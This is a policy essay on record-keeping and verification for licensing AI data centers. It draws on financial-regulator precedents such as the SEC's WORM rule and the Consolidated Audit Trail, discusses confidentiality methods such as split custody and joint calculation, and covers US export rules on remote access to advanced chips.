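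Sensors outside the chip provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's key. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a monitor that measures current with a coil around the supply cable. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the intervals containing prohibited training, under five kinds of disguise. When an operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, but such sensors seem better suited to a rotating sample of machines than to every chip.

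Other checks work without trusted firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses a GPU's timing and memory behavior to estimate whether it is doing real work, even when neither the chip nor its server is trustworthy. The results are statistical, so they would justify an investigation but not prove a violation. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared job, as in Shavit's scheme. An operator that had forged a chip's signature would also have to make the chip's power use, its timing and the results of the repeated work match the forgery.

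The authority would depend on the chip maker even if the enclosures were perfect. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), attestation moves trust to the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets. Nvidia makes the accelerators, certifies their keys, publishes the approved values and runs the verification service. Intel's combined service doesn't remove this dependence, because it forwards the accelerator's evidence to Nvidia.

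An authority could run its own verifier with Nvidia's public reference values. It could also record each chip's public key during an inspection and accept reports only from those chips, which Birkholz and colleagues describe as a way to limit trust to particular devices. The authority would still have to trust that the firmware does what Nvidia claims. A domestic regulator could audit Nvidia and penalize false certificates, although the company has a commercial interest in pleasing its largest customers. A rival government would have no such powers over an American manufacturer.

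The problem is greater when an operator designs its own accelerators, as Google does with its TPUs and Amazon with Trainium. The kind of attestation that *FlashProve-Next* examines doesn't cover either chip. If Google or Amazon added it, the company under inspection would be certifying its own chips. An authority could ask an independent body to examine the design and hold the signing keys. Until such a body existed, the authority would have to rely on power meters, site visits and rerunning computations at some of the largest AI data centers.

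## Whether a rule should name the record-keeping technology

A licensing authority that wanted tamper-evident records could require Merkle trees or signed chip reports in its license conditions, or it could state the result it wanted and let each operator choose a method. Three US regulators have faced this choice, and all three later relaxed their original requirements.

### The SEC's unerasable storage

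In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, adopted Rule 17a-4(f). The rule required brokers to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC (2022) later explained that it had meant the rule to suit any technology but had optical disks in mind. A broker that wanted to use anything else had to give 90 days' notice. In 2003 the SEC accepted systems that combined hardware and software to prevent changes, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. The requirement could apply to these later systems because it specified that records be unalterable instead of naming a product.

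Many brokers ended up running two systems. Their business systems changed with every trade, while the WORM copies were snapshots that were hard to search. SEC staff usually worked with records from the business systems and asked for the WORM copy only when they suspected alteration. The copy had value because it was meant for those cases, but brokers paid a lot for it.

Under the 2022 amendments, a broker may instead use a system that can recreate the original of any changed or deleted record. The system must keep a time-stamped trail of every change, including the identity of any person who made it. The broker's trail is separate from the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of US securities trades.

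The SEC considered the new audit-trail option to be as protective as WORM. That judgment seems too generous when the broker itself is the suspect. The rule does not require the broker to send hashes of the trail to anyone outside the firm, so an administrator with enough control over the system might be able to alter both the record and the trail.

| Type of system | Cost to build | Yearly cost |
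|---|---|---|
| WORM, large broker | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| Audit trail, large broker | $1 million | $120,000 |
| Audit trail, small broker | $100,000 | $12,000 |

The SEC expected about 100 of the 3,508 registered brokers to build a new audit-trail system, at a total initial cost of $35 million including backups. The comparison with WORM is rough because the WORM figures came from trade associations that had petitioned for the change, and the SEC's figures for a large broker's audit trail are exactly a tenth of them. Either sum would be small for a large AI data center. At $1 per accelerator-hour, a fully rented facility with 100,000 accelerators takes in $10 million in just over four days.

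### The CFTC's general standard

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, originally named acceptable storage technologies in its record-keeping rule. According to WilmerHale's *CFTC Rewrites Recordkeeping Requirements* (2017), the 1999 version of Rule 1.31 allowed optical disks, CD-ROMs, and any digital system that met the write-once, read-many (WORM) standard. The rule also required firms to hire an outside technical consultant. In 2012 the agency began requiring firms to keep electronic records in their original file format.

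The CFTC (2017) dropped all three requirements. Skadden's *CFTC Modernizes Recordkeeping Rule* (2017) reports that the agency considered the technology behind WORM and the file-format rule outdated or no longer supported by manufacturers. Firms must now keep records in a form that ensures their "authenticity and reliability." For electronic records, firms also need "appropriate systems and controls" and an up-to-date inventory of the systems required to find and produce the records.

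The new rule is stricter than those phrases suggest. It defines a regulatory record to include any later correction and, for electronic records, the stored data on how and when someone created or modified them. The CFTC removed the named storage media from the rule but kept much of their purpose, explaining that firms still had to maintain a comprehensive audit trail.

Firms lost some certainty in exchange. The clearing company DTCC asked the agency to confirm that its storage method was acceptable, but the agency declined to endorse any technology. The agency also asked whether it should publish technical guidelines, then dropped the idea after the only commenter to respond opposed it.

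The CFTC expected the change to save firms money and impose no new costs, but it gave no dollar figures. None of the 16 comment letters supplied any data.

Trade groups later urged the SEC to copy this approach, but the SEC refused because it wanted a "specific and testable outcome." An inspector can test whether a system recreates an altered record, but a duty to have appropriate controls might add nothing to the basic duty to keep records. This is a good objection to the CFTC's general phrases, but it applies less to the definition of a record, which is much more specific.

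### The FDA's unenforced audit trails

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had more trouble, even though its rule did not name a storage product. Part 11, issued in 1997, lets drug makers and other regulated firms replace paper records with electronic ones if their systems meet certain conditions. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires firms to validate their systems by showing that they work accurately and can reveal invalid or altered records. It also requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails in which changes do not obscure earlier entries.

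The FDA (1997) predicted no net cost to industry, reasoning that firms could stay with paper and would switch only if the benefits exceeded the costs. It estimated the record-keeping burden at 8,000 hours a year across all firms. It also rejected 17 stricter controls that commenters suggested, including one that would have allowed only cryptographic methods for linking signatures to records.

The forecast did not adequately account for firms that already depended on computers and could not easily return to paper. Six years later, the FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) acknowledged concerns that some interpretations of the rule would discourage new technology and raise costs far more than the agency had expected. The FDA said it would interpret the rule's scope narrowly and stop enforcing its requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying.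 It would still enforce Part 11's limits on who could use a system, as well as the record-keeping duties in its other regulations.

Under the narrower reading, a firm that printed its records and relied on the printouts would generally fall outside Part 11, so it could avoid the rule by using records that are harder to search.

The Coalition for 21 CFR Part 11 (2004), an industry group, asked the FDA to revoke the rule, arguing that its prescriptive approach had failed to adapt to changing technology. The FDA had already said it expected to revise the rule, but in June 2026 the validation and audit-trail requirements still read much as they did in the 2003 Code of Federal Regulations. The agency has continued to use guidance to adjust what the rule covers. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that guidance from October 2024 exempts data from wearable devices until it enters the system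 of the company running the study.

Part 11 shows that avoiding product names is not enough to make a rule workable. Firms were unsure which records it covered, and they cannot tell from a requirement to validate a system how much testing will satisfy an inspector.

### Messages that firms never captured

The SEC's largest enforcement campaign over brokers' records was mainly about messages that firms had failed to keep, rather than how they stored their records. In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not kept the messages. The CFTC fined the bank a separate $75 million. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms in such cases, with penalties of more than $2 billion. It settled with 12 more in January 2025 for about $63 million. The CFTC had imposed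 more than $1 billion in penalties on 18 institutions by August 2023.

The messages never reached the firms' archives, so the quality of those archives made no difference. The J.P. Morgan case covered conduct from 2018 to 2020, when the SEC still required WORM and the CFTC had already adopted its general standard, and neither approach prevented the failure.

The cases don't show that firms rarely alter records. Alteration may be harder to discover than a missing message, because the other party often has a copy of the message. WORM storage may also have deterred some firms from altering records.

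Regulators have also punished firms for how they stored records. In December 2016 FINRA, the industry body that examines most brokers, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a format that someone could alter. FINRA did not have to prove that anyone had altered a record, which is an advantage of a specific storage rule.

At a data center, the equivalent of a private text message is a job that an engineer starts by logging in to the machines directly, without using the scheduler.

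### Two sample license conditions

A condition that names the log design might read:

> The operator shall record every job, chip movement and administrator login in a Merkle-tree log that uses SHA-256. It shall send the signed root at least once a minute to two witnesses that the authority has chosen. It shall supply inclusion and consistency proofs on request.

A condition that states the result might read:

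> The operator shall keep records that account for all the time of every accelerator at the facility. The operator shall be able to prove what each record said within five minutes of the event and what has changed since, using evidence that it could not have altered alone. Inspectors may test both duties on records and machines they choose.

Suppose an operator records every job in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit. Under the design condition, an inspector can find the breach within minutes, even if every record is true, by asking the witnesses for yesterday's roots and learning that they never received any.

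The operator also fails the result condition, but it has more room to argue that it complies. It might offer its password controls, an internal audit trail and a letter from its auditor. The inspector would then have to explain why evidence under the operator's control is not enough. The operator might win that argument if the condition required only "appropriate systems and controls." The operator might also satisfy the SEC's audit-trail option, which allows a firm to hold its own trail.

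Another operator might keep a flawless log of the work on 100,000 accelerators but omit the work on 5,000 more. This would break the design condition, which covers every job. But the inclusion and consistency proofs would all succeed, and an inspector who relied on them would find nothing wrong.

The result condition is more useful here because it lets the inspector choose a machine in the hall and demand an account of how its time was used. The missing accelerators are 4.8 percent of the total, so a random sample of 60, each in a different server, would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. This works only if the inspector can reach the hidden machines.

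The authority could add the same test to the design condition, which otherwise has no check on completeness.

Both conditions must also specify when a record becomes official. Brokers raised this question with the SEC, which removed a reference to "interim iterations" from its final rule. A broker's list of trades may change all day, but the audit trail has to cover only the final daily record. That approach would be risky for a month-long training run, which needs an official entry at the start and regular updates.

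### Certainty against obsolescence

If a rule names a design, operators know what to build before they spend money on it. Inspectors can use the same checking software at every site and are unlikely to disagree about whether a proof is valid. A single design matters most to a new authority with few engineers, which might struggle to judge a different system at each data center.

The main risk of naming a technology is that it becomes outdated. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, which had been a US government standard since the 1990s. A license that required SHA-1 would have needed an amendment. Naming a technology also creates a market for it. The FDA expected Part 11 to increase demand for document-management and encryption software. Companies that sell a required product have a reason to oppose changing the requirement, and operators that have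 already paid for one system may resist too.

How much it matters whether a rule names a technology depends on how quickly the authority can revise the rule. Trade groups petitioned the SEC in November 2017, but the audit-trail option did not take effect until January 2023. The CFTC took only about seven months from proposing its new rule to putting it into effect. The FDA announced 23 years ago that it would not enforce its audit-trail provision, but the provision is still in place. A license condition could be easier to update. Singapore's bill, for example, normally requires the regulator to allow only 28 days for objections before changing one.

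The license should contain the result condition, and the authority should publish the Merkle-tree design separately as one approved way to make records tamper-evident. An operator that used the approved design would know that its records met the tamper-evidence requirement, but it would still have to account for all its machines. An operator that preferred another method would have to show that it worked, for instance by altering a test record and letting the inspector try to detect the change. An authority with a few dozen licensees could review such demonstrations, though the SEC could hardly do so for thousands of brokers.

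The authority would also need a procedure for retiring an approved design. If a hash function began to look weak, operators would have to rehash their old records with a stronger one and send the new root to the witnesses before anyone could forge entries under the old function. Otherwise, a log that was sound when the operator made it might no longer prove anything by the end of a ten-year retention period.

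## Who holds the records, and how they stay confidential

A tamper-evident log works the same way wherever the records are kept, so a license must also specify who keeps them. That choice determines what officials can notice. For example, if a rule applies above 69 million chip-hours (about 10^26 operations at the usual 40 percent utilization), a developer could rent 30 million from one operator, 25 million from a second and 28 million from a third. It would have used 83 million in total, but no operator would have recorded more than 30 million.

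| Arrangement | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operators keep the records and inspectors visit | Detailed checks at each site, with few copies elsewhere | Nobody routinely adds up one customer's use across operators |
| The authority collects the records | Comparisons across operators at any time | A single target for hackers |
| A separate central repository collects them | The same comparisons, shared by several authorities | A single target, plus disputes over who controls it and who pays |

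Under the first arrangement, inspectors could find this developer only if they already suspected it and asked all three operators about the same months. Under the other two, a computer could add up each customer's use every night. US securities regulators have tried versions of all three arrangements. Their central repository, the Consolidated Audit Trail, covers orders for American stocks and listed options. It is the closest precedent for a shared database of computing jobs.

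### From questionnaires to a central database

For decades, regulators who wanted to know who had traded a stock sent brokers a questionnaire on blue paper. An electronic version replaced it in the late 1980s and is still in use, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Brokers have ten business days to answer. Their answers cover completed trades but not canceled orders, so regulators can't use them to detect spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders it intends to cancel. An AI authority that asked only about completed rentals of computing power would likewise miss a developer that several operators had turned away.

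FINRA and a group of options exchanges later built their own audit trails, but none covered the whole market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 9 percent, then recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. FINRA (2026) recalled in a letter to the SEC that regulators' data was not good enough to reconstruct the day's orders. The SEC proposed a single audit trail 20 days after the crash and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to design, build and run the system together.

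### How the system follows an order

Brokers and exchanges report each event in the life of an order, including its receipt, routing, modification, cancellation and execution. Suppose a broker receives an order and passes it to a second broker as number 22. The second broker reports receiving number 22 and sending the order to an exchange as number 33. The exchange reports receiving number 33 and completing the trade. The central system finds 22 in both brokers' reports and 33 in the reports of the second broker and the exchange, so it links the events and gives them a single identifier. Firms then have time to correct errors, and regulators get the final version five days after the trade.

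The method works because two firms report each handover. An authority could follow a training run between operators in a similar way, by matching the hashes of saved models in their job records. But the customer, not the operators, moves the model, so the authority would depend on the customer to declare it honestly.

### Twelve years and four times the cost

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. Their first contractor, Thesys, fell behind, and a FINRA subsidiary replaced it in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020, and the exchanges told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was complete, 12 years after Rule 613 was adopted.

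By then it was handling far more data than planned. The 2016 plan projected 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) puts the original 2025 budget at about $249 million. Data volume explains much of the overrun. The price per event fell, since cloud fees stayed near $135 million while the number of events grew by 41 percent in two years.

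Cheaper storage, later deadlines for linking orders and other savings reduced the 2026 budget to $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC also let the system discard older data to save money.

### The dispute over customers' identities

The original plan called for the name, address, date of birth and Social Security number of every individual investor. Critics feared hackers and government surveillance, and the SEC removed the personal details in three steps. In March 2020 it dropped Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of Americans, and in January 2026 it extended that change to everyone else and let the exchanges delete what they had already collected.

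The system still gives each customer a code. The broker converts the customer's tax number into a scrambled value, and a separate part of the system turns that value into the code. Regulators can use the code to follow one customer across several brokers without knowing who the customer is. They have to ask a broker for the name.

The American Securities Association, a trade group for brokers and advisers, also wants to abolish the code. Its objection has some force, because a code that links all of a person's trades is revealing, and a broker can put a name to it with a single answer. Yet without a common code, regulators would lose much of the benefit of a central system. The Financial Information Forum, another industry group, told the SEC that brokers can't reliably identify large traders, who must register with the agency, because a broker doesn't know what its customers buy and sell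 elsewhere. The forum thought regulators could find unregistered large traders by adding up the trades under each code. An AI authority would need to do the same calculation for the developer with three operators.

### Lawsuits over who pays

In 2023 the SEC approved a plan for dividing the system's costs between exchanges and brokers. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it, and the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, vacated the plan in July 2025. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the court objected mainly that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* adds that the SEC had relied on an outdated analysis. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes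 that the ruling left the system itself in place, and the exchanges kept it running on reserves they had already collected.

In March 2026, the SEC approved a two-year replacement that divides the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The same two challengers went back to court within days, and the *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supported them. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's power to require the system at all.

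FINRA blames joint ownership for many of these problems. The committee in charge has 28 votes, and important decisions need 19. Four groups of exchanges hold 21 of them, so two groups can be enough to block a decision. The SEC set the requirements that drove up the cost but did not have to pay for them. SIFMA (2026), the main trade association for brokers, also wanted the SEC to take over the funding and eventually the system.

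On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would send largely the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor it chose. The public has until January 25, 2027, to comment (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). If the SEC adopts the proposal, it will take control of the leading example of a jointly owned repository.

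The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. The clocks used for a data center's job records could be much less accurate, since an error of one second hardly matters in a run that lasts a month.

### What regulators have done with the data

FINRA uses the audit trail to look for insider trading, spoofing and front-running (trading ahead of a large order that the trader knows is coming). It also uses the data to decide which firms and activities to examine, and asks firms for fewer records as a result. SEC staff used the audit trail to study the extreme trading in GameStop shares in early 2021.

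In December 2022 the SEC credited the database with helping it uncover a $47 million front-running scheme. An employee of a large asset manager had told an outside trader about the firm's planned orders and later pleaded guilty. Investigators had to compare the outsider's trades with the asset manager's, which passed through other brokers.

These examples are good evidence that linked records help investigators. They don't show how many cases regulators would have missed without the database, or whether the benefit justifies $156 million a year. FINRA is also not a neutral judge, because its subsidiary earns fees for running the system.

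### What a job history tells a rival

A job history contains no code or training data, but a competitor could learn a lot from it. In the earlier example of four jobs that produced one model, the first run failed after 25 million chip-hours. Generating practice answers and training on them took another 21 million, or about 30 percent of the total. These figures would show a rival lab how the developer divided its computing between the two stages, which the developer may have run many expensive experiments to work out.

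The timing of training runs is also sensitive. The end of a very large run suggests that a new model may be a few months away, so a competitor who knew of it could hurry its own release or cut prices first. A series of restarts suggests a delay. An investor who learned of either before the public did could trade on it.

The operator also has confidential information to protect. A competing cloud company that had its customer list and contract end dates would know whom to approach and when. Repair records could reveal which chips fail most often, and a full inventory would show a foreign government how much computing power the operator has and where.

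Some of this information loses its value quickly. The date of a training run matters much less once the model is public, but the division of computing between stages and the exact location of the chips may stay useful for longer. An authority could therefore publish old start dates while keeping other fields of the same record secret.

### How US law protects business secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. An offender loses their job and can go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but under exemption 4 an agency can withhold confidential commercial information it obtained from someone else.

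The Supreme Court broadened that exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. Lower courts had required proof that releasing such figures would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of secrecy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Operators and AI developers usually keep job histories private, so a promise of secrecy in the license would give these records a strong claim to the exemption. A developer that published its own computing figures would probably lose protection for those figures.

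The protection still has several gaps:

- **Later changes in the law:** The Trade Secrets Act allows any disclosure that another law authorizes, so Congress could make the records public after operators had handed them over.
- **People outside the federal government:** The Act generally doesn't cover contractors or state officials. A company can't sue under it either, though it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its records.
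- **Congress and the courts:** FOIA's exemptions don't let an agency withhold information from Congress, and a court can order disclosure in a lawsuit.
- **The authority's own work:** Exemption 4 covers information from outside the government, so it may not cover an inspector's conclusions. Bank examination reports have a separate exemption, but an AI authority would need Congress to write one.
- **Foreseeable harm:** Since 2016, agencies that withhold records under FOIA have generally had to show that releasing them would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about how this applies to business information.

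Congress could close most of these gaps in the licensing law by forbidding disclosure outright, extending the criminal penalties to contractors and barring private litigants from obtaining the records from the authority. The audit trail's rules already include the last of these measures and prohibit any commercial use of other firms' data. Leaving the records with the operator avoids most FOIA requests, because the Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and controls.

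### Leaks at financial regulators

Laws against disclosure do little to stop a careless official or a hacker. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor*, describes an SEC employee who opened the files of an active investigation from home without permission or any work-related need. She let her adult son look at them and left the room. A screenshot appeared on X on May 10, 2025. The agency's inspector general referred the case to federal prosecutors, who declined to charge either of them.

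A month earlier, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had told Congress that intruders had accessed its executives' and employees' emails. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been able to read about 150,000 emails over more than a year. A leak can also make later supervision harder. According to Bloomberg, JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded to this one by sending the agency less information electronically.

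Neither case involved the audit trail, so they are weak evidence of how secure that database is. They do show that secrets can escape through the case files and emails in which officials discuss their findings. A well-protected database would not have prevented either leak. According to Randall, the audit trail has to support at least 3,000 simultaneous users, and each download creates another copy to protect. The SEC requires access controls and logs of use, but in April 2026 it still asked the public how to stop an official from using the database to target someone for personal or political reasons.

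### Letting officials see less

An authority can limit the damage from a leak by holding less information, but each method makes some kinds of investigation harder.

| Method | Can officials find a customer that splits its work? | Can they investigate a single job? | What a breach of the authority would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated totals | No | No | Industry figures |
| Codes instead of names | Yes, if all operators use the same code | Yes, after asking for the name | Job histories under codes |
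| Reading at the operator's site | Only by visiting every operator | Yes | Inspectors' notes |
| Split custody | Only after opening the files | Yes, if a second keyholder agrees | Encrypted files |
| Joint calculation | Yes | No | One total per customer |

When there are few operators, a published total can reveal roughly how much one of them used. Suppose four operators use 100, 60, 8 and 2 million chip-hours in a month, and the authority publishes the total of 170 million. The second-largest operator can subtract its own 60 million and conclude that the largest used at most 110 million, which is only 10 percent above the true figure. Statistical agencies check for this before publishing a total by subtracting the two largest contributions from it. If the remainder is too small compared with the largest contribution, they withhold the total or combine it with others. An AI authority could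 publish quarterly totals instead of monthly ones, after a delay.

Codes have a similar weakness. They can hide an ordinary stock market investor fairly well because there are tens of millions of investors. But only a handful of companies rent 30 million chip-hours from one operator, and news reports about large contracts could reveal which company a code belongs to. Codes would keep an official from casually looking up a company by name, but a competitor with a stolen copy of the records could still identify companies.

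Having inspectors read records at the operator's site creates the fewest copies and would have prevented an employee from opening them at home. But the operator can see which records an inspector opens and guess the subject of the investigation. Inspectors can partly hide their interest by also opening some records at random.

With split custody, the authority holds an encrypted copy of the records but cannot decrypt it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide the key in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. The operator picks a random number, such as 15, and calculates three shares:

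- Operator: 42 + 15 = 57
- Authority: 42 + 2 × 15 = 72
- Court: 42 + 3 × 15 = 87

Any two shares reveal the key. For example, the authority and the court can subtract 72 from 87 to get the random number, 15, then subtract 15 from 72 twice to get the key, 42. In the real method, which uses much larger numbers and works with remainders, one share alone reveals nothing about the key. The authority could therefore read the file with the operator's consent or, if the operator refused or went out of business, with the court's. A hacker who broke into the authority would get only an encrypted file and one share.

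An operator could deposit an encrypted file of nonsense, so the authority would have to open a few files at random and compare them with the hashes in the operator's log.

Joint calculation suits the problem of the developer with three operators. Each pair of operators agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The operators then send the results to the authority, leaving out any multiples of 1,000. In millions of chip-hours, the calculation might look like this:

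| Operator | True figure | Random numbers | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | +40, +62 | 132 |
| B | 25 | −40, +71 | 56 |
| C | 28 | −62, −71 | 895 |

Operator C's result is −105, which becomes 895 after adding 1,000. The figures the three operators send add up to 1,083, or 83 after subtracting 1,000. The authority learns that the customer used 83 million chip-hours in total, but not how much it rented from each operator. In Boston, dozens of employers used a related method to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing their payrolls, so a few dozen operators should be able to use this one.

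The operators would have to run the calculation for every large customer, because a request about only one would reveal whom the authority suspected. They would also need a shared way to identify customers. If the developer rented through three companies with different names, the calculation would count them as separate customers unless the operators had first identified their owners. An operator could also submit a false figure, though inspectors could later compare it with the totals in the operator's log.

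### Which troubles would recur

The volume of job records would be manageable. Thirty operators, each running 18,000 jobs a day, would produce 540,000 entries, about a millionth of the audit trail's daily load. At the audit trail's 2024 cloud price of about 88 cents per million events, storing and processing them would cost roughly 50 cents a day. Staff and security would cost far more, but the total would not approach $249 million.

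Telemetry, however, should stay with the operators because of its volume. If each operator had 100,000 chips and recorded nine readings per chip every second, the 30 operators together would produce about 2.3 trillion readings a day, nearly four times what the audit trail handles.

The long delay is avoidable too. Running the audit trail involves translating data from several formats. An AI authority could start with a single format and a short list of fields, although operators use different schedulers and would need time to adapt them.

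The same disputes over control and money would recur if the operators had to run a repository together. A few large cloud companies could dominate the committee, as the exchange groups do, and each would have reason to keep its competitors away from its data. It would be simpler for the authority to run the system and for the licensing law to set the fee. Operators might still sue over the amount, but the authority would not have to defend a complicated split of costs between competing groups.

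Personal identities would be less contentious, since most customers would be companies. Business secrecy would be a bigger problem than it is for the audit trail, because one stolen table could reveal the whole industry's training plans.

The authority can avoid most of that risk by leaving job records and telemetry with the operators and collecting only a short monthly return on each large customer. The return would give the customer's code, its total chip-hours and the latest root of the operator's log. Thirty operators with 20 large customers each would file 600 rows a month. From those rows the authority could spot the developer with 83 million chip-hours, and inspectors could then visit the three operators to find out what it had been training. If large developers also filed matching returns, the authority would have two reports of each rental, the safeguard that the audit trail's links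 depend on. There would still be only one report for a developer using its own machines.

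## Records held at data centers abroad

Monthly returns from licensed operators would miss work done in another country. If the third operator in the example above had its machines in Malaysia, the authority would see 55 million of the developer's 83 million chip-hours, and 55 million is below the threshold of 69 million. The authority could not inspect that site without Malaysia's agreement, because a state's officials may not carry out official acts in another state without its consent.

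The United States has partly avoided this problem by regulating the chips. American export law still applies to an advanced chip after it goes abroad, so BIS can set conditions on who receives it and who uses its computing power.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes both decisions and explains that the new rule narrows this position without abandoning it.

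The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use covered chips to supply a significant volume of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted "commercial recommender systems," such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

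"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore

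12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5 chips,

and the 760th H100 crosses it. That is 95 servers of eight chips, which would draw less than a megawatt. A data center that size would be too small to need a license under Singapore's bill. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, it takes only 334 chips.

If the start-up's 10,000 accelerators were H100s, they would total 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold. But TPP measures speed, so the rule does not limit how long a customer may compute. At 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilization, 759 chips would complete 10^24 operations in 38 days and 10^25, the EU AI Act's threshold, in a little over a year. A Chinese developer could therefore reach that threshold without its data center operator needing this license.

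The rule also counts chips across "linked data centers," facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A data center that later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a license, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

The 90-day period for data centers that already served such customers ends on February 17, 2027. After that, those without a license "face future export restrictions." In Morrison Foerster's opinion, BIS's view of the legal status of earlier deployments that served these customers remotely is contestable. An operator with such customers has good reason to keep its old rental records.

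According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

### Proving that a customer stayed below the threshold

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not list the files a data center should keep to prove it checked its customers. It does mention a reporting duty for exporters, who now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company and the exporter reports the shipment.

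An operator that expected questions would need at least these records:

- **Ownership:** each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, with the date of every change. If the customer is a reseller, the operator needs the same details for the companies behind it.
- **Capacity:** the model and number of chips available to each customer at any time, since an average over the month could hide a peak above the threshold.
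- **Network links:** which of the operator's sites share work or data, and since when.
- **Exempt use:** what a customer claiming the recommender exemption said it was running, and telemetry to compare with the claim.
- **Knowledge:** dated notes of each check, because an exporter's duty depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction.

Suppose an operator in Finland rents 480 H100s at one site and 300 at another to a company with a Chinese parent. The first site provides 7.6 million TPP and the second 4.7 million, for a total of 12.3 million. The operator exceeds the threshold only if the sites are linked. To check this, an inspector would need the network plan, which would not normally be in a customer file.

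It is less clear how to count capacity when two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Each has 6.3 million TPP, for a combined 12.6 million. BIS's description of the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Morrison Foerster calls the method of adding up capacity a key issue for public comments. Until BIS clarifies it, a cautious operator would record each company's total and the combined total.

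The ownership test also differs from the 25 percent rule in Egan and Heim's scheme because it depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are based. The Bureau of Industry and Security already applied a similar test to chip sales. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that an exporter needs a license to supply a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Under the November rule, a takeover could immediately push an operator over the threshold even if no chips moved.

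### Conditions on chips sold to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows some chip sales to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15 and lets BIS consider applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

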